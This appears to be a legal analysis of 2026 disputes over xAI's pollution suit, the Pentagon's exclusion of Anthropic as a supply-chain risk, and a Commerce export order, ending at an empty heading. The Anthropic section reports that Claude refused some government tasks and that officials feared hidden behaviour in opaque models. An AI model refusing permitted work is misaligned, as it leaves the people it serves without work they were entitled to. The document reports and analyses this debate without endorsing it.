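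The government relied on *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023) to argue that the judge had only a limited role. The case was brought under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue in the government's name over fraud against it and keep a share of what they recover. Jesse Polansky, a doctor, accused a company of helping hospitals overcharge Medicare. The government at first left the case to him, but years later it intervened and asked the court to dismiss it. The Supreme Court allowed the dismissal, and noted that a judge has nothing to decide when the rules let the government dismiss a case automatically.

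*Polansky* is a weak precedent for the xAI case because the False Claims Act expressly lets the government dismiss a suit over the objections of the person who brought it, and the Clean Air Act has no such provision. A False Claims Act plaintiff is also pursuing the government's claim for money the government lost, whereas the NAACP sued in its own name over pollution that it says harms its members. The Justice Department acknowledged the express dismissal power in a footnote but did not explain why Congress would have left it out of the Clean Air Act if it had wanted the government to have it.

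The government then argued from the structure of the Act, which makes the EPA and the states the main enforcers and lets private suits supplement their work. Anyone who plans to sue over emission limits must give the EPA, the state and the polluter 60 days' notice, and the suit cannot go forward if officials have already started their own case and are "diligently prosecuting" it. The lawyers cited *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), in which the Supreme Court worried that a private group could sue for penalties the EPA had agreed to forgo in return for a company's compliance.

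In the cases the government cited, however, officials had usually taken some action, such as negotiating a settlement or issuing an order, while the EPA had taken none against xAI. The Justice Department answered that its considered decision not to act was itself an exercise of enforcement responsibility, so the NAACP could not claim that the government had failed to enforce the law. If that were right, a citizen suit could proceed only with the government's consent, even though Congress let citizens sue partly because officials might not act.

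The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program found that no court had adopted the government's central argument and that the argument departed from the government's past positions. Erika Kranz, a lawyer at Harvard Law School, said this was the first time the United States had joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to ask for its dismissal, according to KVIA, a Texas television station.

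### The argument from Article II

The Justice Department also made a constitutional argument. Article II gives the executive power to the president, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The department argued that this power includes seeking fines for the Treasury and deciding not to seek them. It said a private group that pursued such fines over the government's objection would be acting as a prosecutor whom nobody in the executive branch could control. When one reading of a statute would raise a serious constitutional doubt, courts prefer another plausible reading, so the government asked Brown to find that it had a right to dismiss the suit.

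The lawyers said most other private suits were different. Someone who sues over job discrimination can recover lost pay, and a business injured by a monopoly can recover damages, but a plaintiff under the Clean Air Act receives no money. The NAACP had also asked for an order to stop the turbines, which looks much more like ordinary relief for an injured neighbor. The Justice Department replied that the penalties alone justified a right to dismiss the entire case.

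The government's biggest obstacle was *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw Environmental Services* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that penalties paid to the Treasury can redress a private plaintiff's injury because they deter further pollution. The Justice Department conceded that *Laidlaw* bound the trial court but said it might argue on appeal that the case was wrongly decided. The department relied on Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent, which called it "constitutionally bizarre" to deprive the government of the choice not to sue.

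The government's position had some support among judges. In a 2024 Clean Air Act case against ExxonMobil in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, Judge Edith Jones and seven colleagues warned that citizen suits could usurp the executive branch's role. Judge Eugene Davis and six others saw no constitutional problem, partly because the government had supported that suit, unlike the NAACP's. According to *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases* (King, 2026), some Supreme Court justices might also be receptive to the government's position.

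A ruling for the government on this ground would help xAI, but it would not establish that national security takes priority over civil suits. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that the argument would let officials end a case that conflicted with any federal priority or with the public interest. The same power might extend to suits under the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, which have similar provisions. Officials could use it to protect businesses with no connection to defense, such as a paper mill or a chicken farm.

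### The order of October 19

The intervention clause names the EPA's administrator, but the Justice Department filed the June motion on behalf of the United States. In July the department told the court that the administrator, Lee Zeldin, also supported the motion, correcting what Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*, described as an apparent mistake.

In August, Brown told the parties by telephone that she intended to deny the dismissal. The government appealed at once and asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the case. The appeals court refused, pointing out that Brown had not yet decided the question. In her written order of October 19, Brown called the appeal premature because her remarks on the telephone had not been a ruling.

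The order let the government join the case but not end it. Brown found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would allow the United States to dismiss a citizen suit on its own, and she did not share the government's constitutional doubts. She wrote that the EPA's position as a primary enforcer did not mean that the federal government kept "complete control over all Clean Air Act litigation".

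Her main reason was that Congress had already specified how federal or state officials could block a citizen suit. They must start their own civil case and pursue it diligently, and neither the EPA nor Mississippi had done so. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reports that she also discussed an amendment that Congress rejected in 1990. It would have let the EPA's administrator take over citizens' claims for penalties and end them, and the government now claimed that the Act already gave it a similar power. Brown gave the rejection little weight because it showed at most that some members of that Congress thought the law did not already give the administrator that power. She was right to be cautious, since a legislature can reject a proposal for many reasons.

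The Justice Department had already argued that forcing officials to prosecute xAI in order to protect it would take away the president's discretion. But the requirement is not very demanding. In its own memorandum, the department cited a decision that a prosecution need not be "far-reaching or zealous" to count as diligent, and others in which a settlement reached after a citizen sued ended the citizen's case. The EPA might still be able to settle with xAI on mild terms and then ask Brown to dismiss the suit. To do so, the agency would have to allege that the company had broken the law and show that the settlement dealt with the violations.

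Brown did not consider the government's security concerns relevant, and the government's own lawyers had told her that its reasons should not affect the outcome. She did not decide whether Grok was important to the military, or whether this could affect a later ruling in the case.

### The opinion of October 30

xAI had filed its own motion to dismiss, and Brown denied it eleven days later in a 28-page opinion. The company had made three arguments, which The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* summarizes. It said that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act were unconstitutional.

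xAI's last argument went further than the government's. xAI argued that the Act's citizen-suit provision itself violates Article II, while the Justice Department wanted Brown to read a dismissal power into the Act so that citizen suits would remain constitutional, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*. Brown rejected xAI's argument, reasoning that citizens who sue are not exercising the government's power because they sue in their own names and on their own behalf, and the penalties redress harm to themselves. This reasoning follows *Laidlaw* and would lose much of its support if the Supreme Court overruled that case. She also rejected the claim that Congress had unlawfully given government power to private parties.

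She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan. The finding matters to xAI because the turbines' mobility was its main explanation for running them without permits. A federal judge has also now disagreed with the state agency about the state's own rules, which are enforceable in federal court because the EPA approved them.

The opinion did not establish that xAI broke the law. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a valid claim. The NAACP still has to prove how many turbines ran, how much they could emit and which requirements applied to them.

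### The government's claim against the NAACP

Brown had told the government to file a pleading by October 23 if it wanted to take part. The government filed a claim against the NAACP, asking her to declare that the right to intervene includes a right to dismiss and that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". It also asked for its legal costs. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOJ Says US Can Ax NAACP Suit Over X.AI Pollution*, notes that the government was still pressing a position for which Brown had found no support days earlier.

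The government seeks no money for pollution in this claim, and the only wrongdoing it alleges is that the NAACP has continued a suit the government opposes. The government probably brought the claim to obtain a formal judgment on the question, which it could then appeal. A party generally cannot appeal a refusal to dismiss until the case is over, when it would be too late for the government to stop the suit.

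*Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) reported on November 30 that the government had asked Brown in late November for permission to appeal immediately, describing the issue as a threshold question that could decide the whole case. Under the usual procedure, a trial judge may certify an order for early appeal if it turns on a controlling question of law on which there is substantial ground for disagreement and an early answer could shorten the case. The appeals court can still decline to hear it.

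The government has a fair case for certification because the question is purely legal, no appeals court has answered it, and a ruling for the government would end the suit. In *Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects the two October decisions to lead to appeals with substantial implications for lawsuits over data centers. If the Fifth Circuit takes the case, the outcome may depend heavily on which three judges hear it, because the court divided so evenly over ExxonMobil.

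### The exemptions Congress wrote into the Clean Air Act

Two main provisions of the Clean Air Act already allow the president to put national interests ahead of pollution rules, but the government's memorandum cited neither.

Section 7412(i)(4) of the Act, as numbered in the U.S. Code, lets the president exempt a stationary source from the standards for hazardous pollutants if the president determines that the technology to meet the standard is not available and that the exemption is in the national security interests of the United States. Each exemption lasts up to two years. The president can renew it and must report it to Congress.

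Under Section 7418(b), the president may exempt a pollution source that belongs to the executive branch from most of the Act's requirements for up to a year at a time, if that is in the "paramount interest of the United States". The president may also exempt uniquely military equipment that the armed forces own or operate, such as weapons and aircraft.

Neither provision fits the Southaven turbines well. A private company owns the turbines, which rules out section 7418(b), even though the Pentagon uses the company's product. Section 7412(i)(4) does cover private companies, but it would affect only the claims about hazardous pollutants, not those about permits and nitrogen oxides. The president would have to find that suitable technology was unavailable, and manufacturers have sold catalysts that reduce formaldehyde from gas turbines for years. The exemption also applies only to stationary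 sources, and xAI had been insisting that its turbines were mobile.

President Trump has nonetheless used that exemption broadly for other industries. He exempted chemical manufacturers from an emissions rule, and environmental groups sued. Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Urges Dismissal of Pollution Exemption Suit* (2026) reported that the Justice Department asked the court in January 2026 to dismiss their case, arguing that the Clean Air Act barred it. If courts agree that nobody can challenge such exemptions, the technology requirement would offer little protection, and a president could probably remove the formaldehyde claim from the xAI case by signing a proclamation.

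A third provision, section 7410(f), covers energy emergencies. A governor can ask the president to declare one and can then suspend parts of the state's plan for a particular plant for up to four months. But the governor must find that the emergency involves high unemployment or a loss of energy supplies for homes, and a shortage of power for training AI models would be hard to describe that way.

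These provisions count against the power the Justice Department claimed. Congress considered when national security should excuse pollution. It required a decision by the president, limited how long an exemption could last and, for private plants, limited the exemption to one class of pollutants. If the department could dismiss any citizen suit for any reason, officials could avoid all of those conditions. The same contrast between the limits Congress set and the broader power officials claimed weakened Truman's position in the steel seizure case.

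### How security could still affect an injunction

Brown had not ruled on the preliminary injunction by the end of October, and apparently still had not by early December. The security evidence, which was irrelevant to the dismissal, would be relevant to that ruling because the *Winter* test requires a judge to weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest.

The closest precedent is *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982). The Navy had been dropping bombs and shells into the sea during training off Vieques, an island in Puerto Rico, without the permit that the Clean Water Act required. The trial judge ordered it to apply for one but let the training continue in the meantime. The Supreme Court held that he could do this because the Act did not require an injunction for every violation. A judge who found that xAI needed permits could likewise give the company time to apply for them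 or replace the turbines.

xAI would not receive the Navy's treatment automatically. Courts defer to officials on military questions, so Brown would probably accept Stanley's judgment that losing Grok would harm military operations. Whether Grok depends on these particular turbines is mostly a question about electricity, and she could decide it from ordinary evidence about how much power the data center uses and where else it could get it.

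That evidence has been changing quickly. Around the end of November the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the region, connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Elon Musk said the link would add almost a gigawatt, about twice the capacity of the first 27 turbines. The utility has not confirmed a figure, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). If Musk is right, the company will struggle to argue that the military needs the temporary turbines. The argument is stronger if the true figure is far below a gigawatt, especially since Skidmore reports that the company intends to expand the site to 1.7 gigawatts.

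xAI's agreement to remove all 69 turbines cuts both ways. It suggests that the company can manage without them fairly soon, but it also lets the company argue that an injunction is unnecessary because the problem will end by itself. Meanwhile the delay has helped xAI. The government has lost every ruling on its attempt to dismiss the suit, yet the NAACP has gone more than half a year without a decision on its request for urgent relief.

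Brown could also order something less than a shutdown. She could require pollution controls, limit the number of turbines or the hours they run, or let the company keep only as many turbines as it needs to replace power it cannot buy. Such an order would reduce the harm to the neighbors without forcing her to decide how much the Pentagon needs Grok.

Even if the court refused the injunction entirely, the claim for penalties would remain. At the maximum rate, a single violation lasting from the day of the complaint to the October 30 opinion would carry a penalty of about $25 million, and the NAACP alleges several violations. Under the Act, judges setting a penalty must consider factors such as the seriousness of the violation and the size of the business, and xAI could raise its work for the military then too. But a penalty of that size would be small next to a $20 billion investment, so the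 undecided injunction matters more to both sides.

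## Anthropic v. Department of War: a developer's usage restrictions and military procurement

In the xAI case, the government cited national security to protect an AI developer from a private lawsuit, but it cited national security against Anthropic, whose terms of use conflicted with what the military wanted to do. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two similar statutes. Anthropic challenged each exclusion in a different court, and by the end of September 2026 it had won one case and lost the other.

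### The contract and the two restrictions

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, recounted the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, in March 2025. The Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

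Anthropic restricts the use of Claude by training it to decline certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and by requiring customers to agree to a usage policy. By January 2026 the policy for military users was looser than the public one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions and could not see directly how the military used its model.

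### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, the department began discussing with Anthropic whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. It told the company to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

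On January 9 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The same month, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an operation that media reports identified as Maduro's capture. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with one of the department's software suppliers. The government's records do not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or ethics. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to it.

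Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

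In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. He gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which on its face covered work unrelated to defense. Anthropic had to keep serving the department for up to six months.

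Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under both statutes on March 3. The department's chief information officer then ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth's main objection was that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use a tool they have acquired. In his view, the law already limits what the military may do, and a supplier whose terms are stricter than the law holds a veto over operations. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It worried about a supplier having the power to set limits at all, and about how those limits might apply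 during an operation.

Michael made the security argument in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, writing that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" through its terms. He later explained that the company's leaders had suggested in December that the department call them in real time to ask for an exception. He also cited the question about the overseas operation. He argued that because AI models are opaque, a supplier could build hidden behavior into one, and that the department could not trust a company that had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

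The department could also point to Claude's refusals. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the appeals court's record included refusals of government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supported the Pentagon's position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, its senior fellow Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argued that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

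### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. It warned that Claude might collect more information about them than its user intended. Amodei said Anthropic based the two limits on what it knew about its models' failures and was not second-guessing the military's expertise. The company also believed that giving up the limits would erode its founding purpose.

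Anthropic denied that it wanted a veto. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) agreed that the department "may choose its contractors" and negotiate its own terms, but objected that Hegseth had bypassed the ordinary procurement rules and used a statute meant for saboteurs.

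Anthropic responded to concerns about interference with technical evidence that a model does not change once the department installs it, and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. An update requires an entirely new model, which the department and outside cloud providers test before they approve it. The government relied heavily on Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem.

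The government offered no evidence against this technical account, and its own position changed. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Anthropic's evidence still did not fully answer the Pentagon's concern, because a model trained to refuse certain tasks may refuse one in the field even if nobody has changed it since installation.

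### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Congress passed the older statute, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared attacks on military networks through foreign-made technology. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to federal agencies generally. The two share much of their language, but a few differences in wording mattered a great deal to Anthropic.

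| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Intended effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
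| What is at risk | The military's national-security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Who must get notice | Committees of Congress | The supplier, in advance, unless national security is urgent |
| Court that hears a challenge | A federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

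Under § 3252 the government had to portray Anthropic as an adversary, which usually means an enemy, while § 4713 let it treat any supplier as the source of the risk. The harder question under § 4713 was whether a company "manipulates" its product by openly building in limits. The word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious code, which suggests hostile conduct, but "manipulate" can also simply mean to control.

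### Judge Lin's injunction and judgment

Anthropic filed both challenges on March 9. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the statute allowed officials to brand an American company a potential adversary for disagreeing with the government, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). The injunction still allowed the department to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

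On August 27 the judge granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, meaning that she ruled without a trial because the parties did not genuinely dispute the material facts. She held that § 3252 concerns covert acts and hacking, so it does not cover a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The provision's history supported her reading. The Senate report from 2010 discussed counterfeit and malicious code, and the Pentagon's own instructions from 2012 described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists "or other hostile elements". She reasoned that many software suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and aired its disagreement. On the government's reading, any supplier that bargained stubbornly could be treated as a potential adversary.

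The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth signed a statement that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them, and his letters to Congress did not discuss any. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with the company. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed because fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

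Lin also found a constitutional violation. The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something like the right to compete for federal work. Officials can act first in an emergency, but she found none because the department decided when to install any new model. With notice, Anthropic could also have corrected the mistaken belief that it could access a model already in use. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision issued nine days earlier that required notice before the Pentagon labeled Hesai, a technology firm, a "Chinese military company".

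Her finding of retaliation rested on the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those measures. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memorandum linked the growing risk to the company's statements in the press. The department had accepted the same restrictions for about two years without recording any supply-chain concern.

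The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had stayed quiet, and Lin held that it had not. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, agencies were reportedly starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, including the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had ordered Anthropic's products removed. Lin saw no sign in these events that officials really feared sabotage.

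The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorized it. But Lin rejected the company's separate claim that the president had no power to tell agencies to stop using its products, because Anthropic had not shown a clear lack of authority. She instead ruled against Trump's order because of the retaliation and the lack of notice.

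### The D.C. Circuit's refusal of a stay

The § 4713 designation stayed in force throughout because only the D.C. Circuit could review it. On April 8 three judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, refused to suspend it while they considered the case. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But they gave wartime procurement more weight than one company's losses. They also wrote in the order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the designation.

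As an immediate result, contractors could not use Anthropic's models on defense contracts, as MeriTalk reported, even though Lin had blocked the parallel designation two weeks earlier. The judges agreed, however, to hear the case quickly.

At the May 19 argument, Kelly Dunbar, a lawyer for Anthropic, said the government had abandoned the theory that the company could switch off Claude during a strike, and that its remaining fear was of hidden limits in future models. He argued that the department could address that fear by controlling which new models it bought, without blacklisting the company, according to Courthouse News.

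### Judge Katsas's opinion

On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the government, in an opinion by Katsas that Rao joined. They read "otherwise manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", according to a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading the supplier's motive does not matter. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the company deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks. RedState reports that he therefore called manipulation a "certainty", not merely a risk.

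Katsas's factual reasons in the D.C. Circuit's opinion were that Anthropic admitted encoding restrictions into Claude, that those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He described a "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

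According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that Anthropic's training methods could constrain operations without any later interference by the company. Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach installed models therefore did not help it. The majority also accepted the department's showing that no less restrictive measure was available.

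The department violated § 4713's requirement that a supplier get notice and a chance to respond before it is excluded. The majority called this harmless because a response would not have changed Hegseth's decision. It also rejected the constitutional claim about notice, since the department had told Anthropic promptly and let it contest the exclusion afterwards. The department denied the company's request for reconsideration, according to MLex. On the First Amendment, the majority found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI.

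### Judge Henderson's dissent and the word "manipulate"

PJ Media reports that Henderson argued the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended. At the May argument, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by the company and that the department had failed to support its claims.

Judges usually read lists in a way that supports her view. When a general phrase such as "otherwise manipulate" follows specific examples, they often limit it to things of the same kind, and sabotage and malicious code are both hostile acts. The majority's reading would also cover much ordinary business. Every software developer controls what its product will do, and many block some uses, so Anthropic's lawyers could fairly warn that the statute now presumptively reaches every government contractor.

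The majority can answer that Congress put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function" but not before "manipulate". Congress also wrote "any person" in 2018, eight years after using "adversary" in a similar provision. These are good reasons to think the newer law does not require an adversary. They are weaker evidence that it covers a limit the supplier has openly disclosed, because a person who is not an adversary could also be an insider or a careless subcontractor.

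Section 4713 also requires an agency head to find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. If courts examined those findings closely, the broad definition would do less harm to ordinary suppliers. In this case the majority accepted them, although the department could have declined to buy new versions of Claude.

Claude also refused tasks because of its training, not because of the two contract terms. Those terms, which banned autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, were promises by the customer that Anthropic could not enforce through the model, and removing them would not have changed how Claude was trained. The government's lawyers made a similar point when they told Lin that the department feared hidden changes to a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". The majority's concern about unexpected refusals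 is reasonable, but it would apply to any developer that trains a model to decline requests, including one that had signed the Pentagon's clause.

### Differences that the wording does not explain

The courts applied different statutes, which can explain why Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk in San Francisco but was one in Washington. Katsas distinguished Lin's ruling on that basis and did not say that she had misread § 3252. An early Lawfare analysis had accepted that Claude posed reliability problems for the government but argued that the designation exceeded what Congress had authorized. Lin reached the same conclusion about § 3252, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed about the other statute.

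The courts may have disagreed about motive because they reviewed different measures. Lin considered a government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings, and a disagreement over a military contract could hardly justify either. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's supply chain, which is much closer to what a customer might do after negotiations fail. The wording does not explain the disagreement about motive, because the First Amendment is the same in both courts.

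Lin and the majority in Washington also disagreed about whether notice would have mattered. Lin thought Hegseth might have reconsidered, while the majority was sure he would not have. The majority may well have been right about Hegseth. But if skipping notice is harmless whenever an official is determined to act, the requirement gives the least protection to companies whose opponents in government have already made up their minds.

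### Rehearing and the appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had misread the statute, excused the missing notice, departed from the court's own decisions on due process and ignored direct evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

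That is hard to reconcile with how widely the majority's definition could apply. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The full court had apparently not decided by early December. The side that loses there can ask the Supreme Court for review.

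According to Mondaq, Lin's permanent injunction in the San Francisco case still covered the § 3252 designation and the related agency actions after the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government had appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit decided. Because the March injunction was temporary, the government has to appeal Lin's final judgment to overturn her findings.

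### What the government overrode

Nobody in either case disputed that the department could stop buying from Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets the department keep the company out of subcontracts and tell contractors not to use Claude on department work. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The government cannot enforce Trump's government-wide ban or Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings while Lin's injunction stands. Its lawyers had told her that the § 3252 designation still let defense contractors use Claude in work for other customers, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

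The two restrictions are still in Anthropic's terms. The government has made them expensive to keep, but no court has ordered the company to drop them. Katsas upheld a decision about whose products the department may exclude. He did not hold that a developer must let the military use its model for every lawful purpose.

The cost to Anthropic is uncertain. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the department, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing. Judge Lin gave that little weight because her injunction had been protecting Anthropic at the time. Both sides' figures reflect the combined effect of all the measures, so they are a poor guide to the cost of the narrower exclusion that the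 D.C. Circuit upheld.

### "Any lawful use" clauses

The Pentagon can remove usage restrictions more quietly by writing contracts in which suppliers give them up. Hegseth's January memorandum requires "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services. A developer that signs accepts that the law, not its own policy, limits what the military does with the model. The department does not have to make a finding of risk or notify Congress, and the developer would have little to challenge in court.

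The department can win concessions on usage restrictions through negotiation. Anthropic had agreed to drop every restriction except two before the dispute became public. Hegseth said in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the department. OpenAI and the department reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to staff as "safety theater".

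The clause is a commercial term, and a company can refuse it. But the September ruling makes refusing riskier, because the developer may now lose its place in other contractors' defense work as well as its own contract. That gives the department considerable leverage even if it never uses § 4713 again. Smaller developers that depend on defense work would probably find it especially hard to refuse.

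The clause binds only the companies that sign it, and a later secretary could withdraw the instruction. It also doesn't specify who decides whether a use is lawful. The department's lawyers would usually decide first, and a developer that could not see how the military used its model would rarely know enough to object. The clause limits surveillance only as far as the surveillance laws do, and Anthropic considered those laws out of date. Congress could change them for every supplier at once, while a usage policy covers only the products of the company that wrote it.

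## The June 2026 export-control order and federal checks on model release

Anthropic lost its military business when the Pentagon excluded it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and, citing national security, barred the company from giving foreigners anywhere access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against use in hacking, to the public on June 9. Commerce sent its order on June 12, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. The order took priority over Anthropic's contracts with its customers for the nineteen days until Fable 5 returned on July 1.

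### What Commerce ordered

The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The government did not publish it, but Bloomberg and Reuters obtained copies. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic "must submit an application for an individually-validated license" before it exported or transferred either model to any country or any foreign person, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, unless they had permanent residence or a similar status. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

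Lawyers call this instrument an "is informed" letter. It privately notifies one company that a particular kind of transaction now requires a license, whereas Commerce's ordinary export rules are published and apply to every company. Just Security, an online law journal, notes that Commerce has often used such letters to limit sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Because it could not check its users' nationality in real time, it also cut off Americans, whose access Lutnick had not restricted.

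### The reasons each side gave

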